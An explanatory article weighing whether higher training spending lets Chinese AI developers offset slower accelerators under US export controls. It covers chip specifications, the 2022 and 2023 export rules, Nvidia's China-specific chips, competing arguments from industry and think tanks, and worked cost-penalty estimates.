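# Can higher training spending offset slower accelerators under compute export limits?

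## What the export limits restrict and how a training run uses chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the fastest chips for artificial intelligence (AI). An industry source quoted in the Taipei Times in May 2023 thought a large Chinese company could make up for chips half as fast by paying twice as much, since a $10 million job would only become a $20 million one. Whether that estimate is right depends on what the money buys in a training run and which property of the chips the rules limit.

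### What a training run computes

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it uses the text it receives to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, software compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. A developer's R&D compute includes both this run and the experiments and data generation that come before it.

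Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters requires a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP. The total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the passages, but it is close enough for comparing training runs.

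DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the company published its figures. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula takes the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the run at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800 processors, which cost $5.576 million at an estimated $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so the run lasted about eight weeks.

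If the chips had been half as fast but otherwise identical, DeepSeek would have needed 4,096 of them for the same eight weeks, or 2,048 for sixteen weeks. At the same hourly price per chip, either option would have cost about $11 million. This is the simplest form of the doubling argument, and it depends mostly on the assumption that the chips are otherwise identical.

### What a chip contributes

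An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Makers quote a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Dividing DeepSeek's training compute by its chip-hours gives about 330 trillion FLOP/s for each H800, a third of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

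Chips fall short of their peak speed even when they run only large matrix multiplications. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite benchmark trials in which Nvidia's H100 reached 70 to 75% of its peak on this work. Most of the additional loss in a real training run occurs because the arithmetic units sit idle while waiting for data.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number, so comparisons between chips mean little unless the format is the same. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits reduces precision but speeds up the work. Halving them roughly doubles a chip's output, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research institute that keeps data on AI hardware. The common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and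 there is little room to shrink them further. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the H800's peak speed is about twice as high as at 16. Measured against that higher peak, its utilisation was nearer a sixth.

A chip's arithmetic units receive data from the chip's own memory and from other chips. Modern accelerators carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between chips. Large models depend on it because they do not fit in one chip's memory. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone fill about 1.3 terabytes, nearly seventeen times the 80 gigabytes on an H100, and training has to store several more numbers for every parameter. Developers therefore split the model across chips, which pass partial results to one another while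 processing a batch. They also run many copies of the model side by side on different text, and the copies must combine their adjustments before the next batch begins. When these exchanges take longer than the arithmetic, extra FLOP/s do not speed up training.

The table lists the chips that matter most in this dispute. The figures for the A100, H100, B300, 910B and 910C come from Blablová and Rahman. The H800's link speed comes from a specification sheet described in the Taipei Times, and the other entries follow the makers' specifications. The Ascend 950 figures are those Huawei announced in September 2025 for the training version, with the speed given at 8-bit precision.

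| Chip | Year | Speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | 989 | 3,300 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1,600 | 392 |
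| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3,200 | 540 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1,000 (at 8 bits) | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A buyer cares less about a chip's speed than about its price-performance, the FLOP/s obtained per dollar of hardware. Nvidia's leading chip of 2016 cost $5,700 and its 2022 H100 cost $34,000, but Epoch AI estimates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. A chip with half the speed at half the price has the same price-performance, so buying the same total peak FLOP/s costs no more in hardware.

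All this fits into one expression for the cost penalty, the cost of a run on restricted chips divided by its cost on the best unrestricted ones. Write S for peak speed, U for utilisation and P for the price of a chip-hour, with 0 marking the unrestricted chip and 1 the restricted one:

cost penalty = (S₀ ÷ S₁) × (U₀ ÷ U₁) × (P₁ ÷ P₀)

If the chip is half as fast and everything else is equal, the penalty is 2. If slower links also reduce utilisation from 33% to 25%, the penalty rises to about 2.6. If the seller then halves the price, the penalty falls to 1.3. The industry source's $20 million figure assumes that the utilisation and price ratios are both 1. It also assumes that the extra chip-hours are for sale, which the formula doesn't account for.

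### The 2022 limits and the chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, set the first broad limits on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The rule required a licence for chips that met two conditions, and the bureau said it would deny most applications by default.

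One condition was a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, between the chip and other chips, excluding memory. The other was processing performance, which the bureau calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It set the threshold at 4,800. Multiplying by the bits prevents a maker from avoiding the limit by choosing a different number format, since 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

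The limits were just low enough to cover the A100, then the standard training chip. It scores 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Government sources told CSIS that officials knew the rule would block the A100 and the upcoming H100, and inferred that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Officials also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China that exceeded one limit but not the other.

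It took far less, because Nvidia did not have to design a new chip. Its chips contain electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to isolate a defective part. Nvidia turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing fuses to slow the links, leaving the processing speed unchanged. The H800, a version of the H100, needed some minor re-engineering. Its score of about 15,800 was more than three times the performance line, but the limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, and its links, at 400 gigabytes per second, were too slow to meet the second. Chinese developers could therefore still buy chips with the H100's class of processing speed. The half-speed chip in the industry source's example had slower links, not half the FLOP/s, and how much that slowed a training run depended on how much the run had to communicate.

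### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem internally by December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule in October 2023 as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau wrote that it had learned of further chips that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. It also cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries to block those routes.

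The bureau dropped the link condition for the chips themselves. The document is a little confusing here, because the bureau wrote in one reply to a commenter that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter. But the revised entry for restricted chips contains no such figure, and JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a legal summary of the rule, records its removal. From then on, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more was restricted however slow its links were, and both the A800 and the H800 were over that score.

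The bureau then added a measure called performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The bureau said the measure was meant to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of about 6.0. If the design were split into two half-sized chips, each would score only about 2,500, well under 4,800, but would still have a density of about 6.0.

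This created two tiers. The upper tier covers any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and any chip scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. The bureau reviews applications to export these chips to China with a presumption of denial. The lower tier covers chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter could send a lower-tier data-centre chip to China after notifying the bureau, which gave itself 25 days to review the notice. Chips scoring below 4,800 were in neither tier if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

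The bureau's defence of the density measure assumes that a buyer can combine many small chips to match fewer large ones. The bureau also said that the less powerful chips in the lower tier could still train large AI systems if used by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". It therefore accepted much of the argument that more spending can make up for slower chips. The bureau assumed this rather than measuring it, but the assumption explains why it lowered its thresholds so far. A chip with half the H100's arithmetic speed would score about 7,900, which is well within the upper tier.

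The chips Nvidia could still sell freely were much slower than that. At 16 bits, a score of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion FLOP/s, and the H20, which Nvidia built for China after the rewrite, runs at 148 trillion. The H20 has the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. This lowers its density to about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for the lower tier. Matching the peak arithmetic of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, so analysts who total different chips in H100-equivalents count each H20 as about 0.15.

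The H20's links are still as fast as the H100's, and its memory is faster, because the 2023 rule restricted neither. The H800 had full arithmetic speed but slow links. Developers who moved from the H800 to the H20 gained faster communication between chips but needed more chips for the same amount of arithmetic. Methods that help with slow links may do little to reduce the number of chips needed.

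### From the speed of chips to their number

Nvidia's exports were never the only source of chips, since China also has its own, which use HBM. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of HBM to China when sold as a separate component, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production. As with processors, the bureau based the limit on density so that chip designers could not avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

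The bureau argued that faster processors need a similar increase in memory capacity and bandwidth to reach their full capability. It also argued that China's own advanced chips relied on imported HBM, so withholding the memory would slow the effort to make such chips there. The limit did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because the processor's own score determined whether the whole product needed a licence. An H20 could therefore still go to China with its memory attached, but a Chinese chip designer could no longer freely import the same kind of memory for its own processors.

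This works differently from a ceiling on chip performance, which raises the number of chips that a training run needs. If the permitted chips are on sale, the buyer can compensate for their lower speed by buying more of them, and the total cost depends on their price-performance.

Slow links between chips lower utilisation. Buying more chips may not fix this, because spreading a run over more chips usually means exchanging more data. Better software can help by reducing the amount of data exchanged or by transferring it while the chips are computing. DeepSeek appears to have done this with the H800. CSIS reports analyst Ben Thompson's view that many of the company's design choices suit a developer with limited interconnect bandwidth.

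A limit on the number of chips, rather than their properties, is the hardest for a larger budget to overcome. A rich company can outbid its domestic rivals for the existing supply, but even at twice the price it cannot buy memory stacks that no supplier may ship. The HBM rule and the controls on chipmaking equipment are both limits of this kind. A refused export licence has the same effect on a buyer, so the 2025 and 2026 decisions on which Nvidia chips could go to China matter. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* indicate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

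## The two answers and the arguments for each

People who think higher spending can offset the limits argue that a Chinese developer can end up with the same model as an American one by paying more for the same training run. Their opponents reply that matching the leading American models takes far more computing power each year, so a Chinese developer will eventually run out of chips to buy or money to buy them with. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the first considers a fixed training run and the second considers keeping up as runs grow, but they also disagree about facts.

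### The case that spending is enough

*China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), a Reuters report of 3 May published by LBCI, found that the October 2022 rules were having minimal effects on Chinese technology companies. Nvidia had announced the H800 in March and was selling it to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, though not yet in high volumes. Industry experts expected the H800 to take 10 to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks and thought it could double some costs.

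The anonymous industry source's figure of $20 million for a training run that would otherwise cost $10 million applies to the worse case. The source disliked the extra cost but said it was "not a problem" for Alibaba or Baidu. The argument is that a slow chip does the same arithmetic as a fast one, so the finished model is just as good, and a company of that size can afford the larger bill.

Naveen Rao thought the penalty was much smaller. He ran MosaicML, a startup that helped customers run AI models on limited hardware, and he estimated that the H800's slow links would slow a whole system by 10 to 30%. If a $10 million training run took that much longer at the same hourly price, it would cost $11 million to $13 million. Rao added that developers could get around the limits with better algorithms, and he didn't expect a real barrier for about ten years. His company sold that kind of help,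 so he knew the subject well but also had a reason to be optimistic. Charlie Chai, a Shanghai analyst with 86Research, said the AI companies his firm talked to saw the handicap as small and manageable.

Reuters also cited Tencent, which expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. According to Jiemian News' *Tencent launches new HCC*, Tencent was comparing the new cluster with its own previous one. The figure shows that Chinese buyers were still getting faster hardware from one generation to the next, but it doesn't measure how much slower H800s were than H100s. Four days on H800s could mean a little over three days on H100s if Rao's estimate was right, or two days if H800s doubled training time.

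Cade Daniel, a software engineer at the San Francisco startup Anyscale, expected the restriction to have less impact because researchers were making models smaller to save money. Smaller models need fewer chips and less communication between them. Two years earlier, he said, the industry had expected models to keep growing, and if that were still true, the restriction would have had "a lot more impact".

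*Whack-a-Chip* (2024), by Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, develops Rao's point about algorithms at greater length. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released openly in November 2024. Tencent states in its notes on the code that it trained the model on H20s, Nvidia's slowed chips for China. Gupta and colleagues checked this against the training scripts, which call a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, use a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and rely on a direct transfer between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. These features narrow the possibilities to a few chips, but only Tencent's statement identifies the H20.

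Gupta and colleagues then list the methods that made the run possible. Like DeepSeek-V3, Hunyuan-Large uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Tencent trained it partly at 16 bits instead of 32, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to divide everything training has to store among the chips while limiting communication between them. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the usual H100, so a model needs splitting into fewer pieces. American university laboratories use many of the same tricks because they can't get enough good chips either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that any threshold based on chip performance becomes less effective as software gets more out of the chips below it. If Washington lowers the threshold, they expect Nvidia to design another chip just below the new one.

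The example shows that such a run was possible, but its cost is less certain. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That is hard to reconcile with its peak 16-bit speed, which is only about 15% of the H100's. If 15% is the better guide to training, Tencent needed about five times as many chips as the three-quarters figure implies. Gupta and colleagues also compare Hunyuan-Large with other openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the strongest closed models of the time.

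A bolder version of the argument is that the chip shortage itself leads engineers to find better methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) contrasts American engineers, who could add more chips, with DeepSeek's, who had to find ways to train efficiently. If so, the controls may even speed up Chinese progress, since China will have the efficient methods and eventually its own advanced chips. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and states that donors do not influence its findings.

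In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow there, argued that China as a whole doesn't have to match the United States in AI chips. He estimated that the United States would have about three times as many by the end of 2025, but in his view China only needs one laboratory to gather enough chips for a leading training run. He compared the situation to nuclear deterrence, where a country can have enough weapons without having as many as its rival. The largest American training cluster at the time, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought China could already build one of that size, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

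Harithas's count treats different chips as roughly equivalent, but matching the peak arithmetic performance of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, a far larger cluster to build and run. He also expects a single leading training run to need millions of chips by 2030. At that scale, he says, assembling a cluster from smuggled, modified and domestic chips "will hit a wall". He therefore supports the first answer for the near term and the second for the long term.

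By 2026 people were applying the 2023 argument to Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the fullest version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang said that training is parallel work and that China has abundant energy and even fully powered data centres standing empty, so it can use four or ten times as many chips without worrying about how much electricity each one uses. When Patel objected that Huawei's Ascend 910C had only a half to a third of the H200's capabilities, Huang replied that "they use twice as many."

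Huang also said that China's 7-nanometre chips were essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that developers had trained most current models on Hopper. Smaller nanometre figures refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology. His comparison is generous to China, because Nvidia's last 7-nanometre AI chip, the A100, belongs to the generation before Hopper.

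Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, made the point more modestly in The Standard's December 2026 report *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He said companies that rely on Chinese chips have to use more of them and "pay for it in power and cost". They can afford to because Chinese electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. This is close to what the anonymous source said in 2023, except that the state now pays part of the cost.

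### The case that spending is not enough

The Reuters report also contained the main reply. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the gap between Chinese and unrestricted products would grow quickly "as training requirements continue to double every six to 12 months". Nvidia said the rules required it to make products with a widening gap between the two markets.

According to the Taipei Times, a chip executive who had talked with the regulators said they had to avoid immediate disruption while degrading China's capability over time. This was partly because a sudden shock might drive Chinese customers to abandon American chips and put more effort into their own. If so, officials had planned for the handicap to be manageable in May 2023, and its small size then is weak evidence about whether the rules would work later.

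Dally's premise affects the Chinese developer's costs in two ways. Suppose chips get no cheaper and the cost penalty stays at a factor of 2. If training requirements double every year, a run that costs $10 million on unrestricted chips will cost $80 million after three years. If they double every six months, it will cost $640 million. The Chinese developer pays twice as much, so its extra cost rises from $10 million to between $80 million and $640 million. The penalty also rises if the export limit stays fixed while unrestricted chips improve.

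Dally and Daniel can't both have been right about where training was heading. Chris McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the compute needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, close to Dally's faster rate. But Daniel was talking about model size, and training compute also depends on how much text models are trained on. He could have been right that models were shrinking and still wrong about how much the restriction would matter.

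McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses this growth to argue that China needs both good chips and very many of them. A country's total computing power is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Huawei admits that its chips are weaker and says it will make up for this with larger numbers, which is the spending argument applied to a whole industry. McGuire thinks this argument fails because the export controls on chipmaking equipment hold Chinese factories at 7 nanometres and limit how many chips they can make. Nvidia keeps improving its chips and producing more of them, so even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would, by his figures, leave it below half of Nvidia's.

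On this argument, China is willing to pay for chips but cannot get enough of them. McGuire wrote in opposition to the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200. In his view, China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and computing power is the only input where the United States has a clear advantage. He argues that selling H200s in large numbers would let China buy computing power it could not otherwise get.

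Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed a different part of the spending argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), arguing that cheaper training does not lead developers to buy fewer chips. DeepSeek had just released models close to the leading American ones at a much lower reported cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

Amodei begins with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more computing power. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone found a method twice as efficient, a developer could reach 40% for $5 million and save the rest. Amodei says developers instead spend the original $10 million or more on a better model, because greater capability is worth so much to them.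 He guessed that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would put DeepSeek's low cost in line with the trend. He also expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods soon and use them in training runs costing billions.

If this is right, the cost of a fixed $10 million job, as in the anonymous source's example, is the wrong thing to compare. A Chinese company can pay double for that job, but its rivals will have moved on to a larger one by the time it finishes. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He did not think the controls had ever been meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that it is hard to hide $10 billion, let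 alone $100 billion. CSIS's Harithas also expected the decisive scale to be millions of chips, but several years later.

Amodei adds that the price of a final training run leaves out most of what a developer spends. Press reports, which he could not confirm, said DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion by his estimate. The training run it published cost less than $6 million. The other chips were for experiments and models not yet ready. Doubling the number of chips in the company would add another $1 billion, compared with about $6 million for doubling the cost of the run.

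The argument depends on the developer wanting to keep up. It is much weaker for a company content to match last year's best model, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling. The anonymous source said only that the training task was possible for Alibaba or Baidu, and Amodei's essay doesn't contradict that.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI, takes the argument further. It calls algorithmic improvements a multiplier of computing power, "not a substitute for it". If one developer has ten times the computing power of another and both find a method that is three times as efficient, the first still has a tenfold advantage. Finding such methods also requires computing power for experiments, so the developer with more computing power should find more of them. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI models do more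 of the research.

One objection is that Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic itself claims an American lead of only "at least several months", with some uncertainty. It attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, remote access to chips in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. By this explanation, the laboratories stayed close by getting round the limits, and paying more for slower chips contributed little.

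That may be true, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to test, because the company could attribute a wide gap to working controls and a narrow one to leaks. Checking whether the controls leaked requires evidence about which chips Chinese developers used and how many.

### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they strengthen Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. He said that Chinese companies had taken the rest and that the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He made the same argument to Congress on 1 December 2026, warning that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale",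 according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*.

He argues that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the revenue to build better ones and leads programmers to write software for them. Even if money can't buy enough chips in China today, the controls may therefore create the industry that sells them later. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that Chinese factories still can't challenge American and allied producers.

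Patel pressed Huang on the tension between two of his claims, that Nvidia would win Chinese customers because its chips are better and that China is getting on fine without them. In May 2026 Huang even said that China had "all the chips they need", in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. Huang told Patel that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese buyers choose Huawei's chips, but it doesn't show that they can train equally good models on them.

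Chinese buyers have also been less eager for second-best American chips than the spending argument suggests. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that China would no longer accept degraded chips, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang says this is because China has alternatives. McGuire thinks the earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, since any additional chips would have helped Chinese developers.

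Nvidia has a large financial interest in the question. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and the company wrote off billions of dollars of H20 stock when Washington stopped those sales in 2025. Nvidia accepts some limits on sales, and Huang told Congress that national security must set the boundaries and that America should get the best chips first. But the company's emphasis has changed with its situation. In 2023, when it was selling the H800 under the new rules, it stressed that the products it sold in China would fall further and further behind. By 2026, it had lost most of that business, and Huang was stressing how little this held China back.

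Anthropic, by contrast, sells AI models and would benefit from tighter controls, which would make it harder for its Chinese competitors to catch up. In its paper, it also asks for government action against distillation, which it says these laboratories use to copy its work. Huang told Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "all for the benefit of one company". Anthropic says it is concerned about what an authoritarian government could do with the strongest models. Both companies know the subject better than most outsiders, but their factual claims need independent support.

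### Where the two sides part

Estimates of what the same computation costs differ partly because they describe different chips. Rao's estimate of 10 to 30% was for the H800, which kept its full arithmetic speed, so it is of little use for the H20 or the Ascend 910C. Huang and Patel also disagree about whether linking more chips can make up for weaker ones. Huang treats training as work that any number of chips can share. When Patel objected that Chinese chips had to use older memory with much lower bandwidth, Huang replied that Huawei was a networking company and could link enough chips to compensate. If he is wrong, a cluster with enough total FLOP/s on paper will spend much of its time waiting for data.

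The two sides disagree about chip supply and about what Chinese companies can afford. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a year, whereas McGuire's most generous assumption for 2025 was 800,000. Wu thinks Chinese companies can afford the extra chips and electricity, while Anthropic says they lack the revenue and capital to compete even if they had the chips. McGuire accepts that Chinese cloud companies spend far less than American ones, but he attributes this mainly to the chip shortage. If he is right, their current spending is a poor guide to what they could afford.

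How long any answer holds depends on how fast training costs grow. If Dally's doubling continues, the added cost of slower accelerators, which Alibaba could ignore in 2023, becomes a serious expense within a few years. Under Daniel's forecast, it stays small. Better algorithms could slow the rise in cost, but Huang and Anthropic disagree about how much algorithms have contributed to AI progress. Huang says that most advances in AI came from algorithms, and that China's many researchers are therefore its fundamental advantage, while Anthropic says that most capability gains have come from using more computing power.

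## What the same computation costs on restricted chips

The industry source's doubling, from $10 million to $20 million, depends on a short calculation. Divide the training compute by the speed a chip sustains, which is its peak FLOP/s times its utilisation, and the result is the number of chip-seconds the run needs. Multiplying by the price of a chip-second gives the cost:

cost = training compute × price per chip-second ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

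The cost penalty is the cost of a training run on the slower chip divided by its cost on the faster one. The amount of training compute cancels out of this ratio. Halving the speed doubles the cost only if both chips cost the same per second. Sellers rarely charge the same for both, so most of the disagreement about the penalty is about prices.

### What a chip-second costs

A developer that rents chips knows the price from its contract, but one that owns them has to decide how much of the purchase price to count toward a single run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value that the hardware loses during the run. It assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips do more per dollar. An H100 bought for $34,000 then costs a little over $1 an hour in its first year, before adding the rest of the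 server, the networking and the electricity.

Across the 41 leading models studied, the chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, the networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. Estimates based on public cloud rental prices were about twice as high. The choice of method greatly changes the estimated bill, but it has less effect on the cost penalty for using restricted chips, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same method.

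A training run can cost much less than the hardware it uses. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. A developer that needed twice as much hardware would need another $800 million up front, even if it could spread the expense over many later runs. Slower chips don't raise salaries, however. For the four models whose full development cost Cottier and colleagues estimated, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, so doubling the cost of hardware and energy would have raised the total by 51 to 71%.

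### An H200 cluster against a B300 cluster

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, ran the calculation for whole clusters in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It compared the H200 with the B300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. IFP was warning that H200 exports would erode the American lead, and a low cost penalty for using the H200 supports that warning because it makes the chip more useful to Chinese developers. But IFP published its inputs, so anyone can check the result.

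The unit is a server with eight chips. A B300 server does 36 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s) and an H200 server does 16, so a developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. IFP then compared three kinds of cost:

- It assumed that the servers' purchase prices stand in the same ratio as their median cloud rents, $22.58 and $41.24 an hour. The H200 servers therefore cost 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24, or 1.23 times as much.
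- It assumed that networking costs the same per chip whatever the chip, which makes it 2.25 times as expensive.
- An H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and a B300 server 15.1, so energy costs 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1, or 1.52 times as much.

From Cottier and colleagues' data, IFP took servers to be 71% of the B300 cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. The penalty is then:

0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

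IFP rounds this to 50% extra. Networking contributes 24 of the 45 percentage points, the servers 16 and energy 5.

Networking contributes the most to the penalty, and its contribution is also the least certain. Cottier and colleagues assumed that networking was a constant 19% of hardware cost rather than measuring it in each cluster. A slower chip has less data to send each second, so a builder might connect it with cheaper equipment than a B300 needs. If networking costs scaled with total speed instead of the number of chips, the penalty would be about 1.2. A developer that rents would face a similar penalty, because cloud rent normally includes networking and power. Based on IFP's rents alone, the H200 costs 23% more for the same peak arithmetic.

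Between January and October 2026, H200 rents rose 160%, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year, contrary to the usual assumption that hardware steadily loses value.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists hourly rents per chip for 28 November: $10.85 for the B300, $6.88 for the H200 and $2.95 for the H100. Putting the new H200 and B300 rents into IFP's formula raises the penalty to 1.6. The H100 matches the H200's arithmetic speed but rents for much less, so its penalty is 1.0. By this estimate, an American developer could match a B300 cluster's 8-bit speed with H100s and pay no more. The H200 probably rents for more than the H100 because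 its larger and faster memory helps with inference (running a finished model).

These average rents may understate the price of training, because large training runs need large blocks of chips with good networking. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Elon Musk said in December 2026 that prices for such blocks were rising, while prices for blocks below about 5,000 chips were falling.

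### Half-speed chips and much slower ones

Nvidia's B30A, a version of the B300 proposed for China, would have matched the half-speed chip in the source's example. It had one piece of processor silicon instead of two, which halved both its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. The Trump administration decided against exporting it in November 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) used reported prices of about $22,500 for a B30A card and $53,000 for a B300. Other server parts don't get cheaper with the chip, so IFP put the price of a B30A server at 55% of a B300 server's. Two B30A servers would cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server, with twice the networking and about 0.8 times the energy. Overall, the same computation would cost 1.24 times as much on B30As, and nearly all of the increase comes from networking.

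The table applies the method to other chips. It shows each item's cost as a multiple of the cost of the same item in a B300 cluster of equal speed, using 8-bit precision where the chip supports it and 16-bit where it doesn't.

| Chip | Servers needed per B300 server | Server cost | Networking cost | Energy cost | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B30A | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
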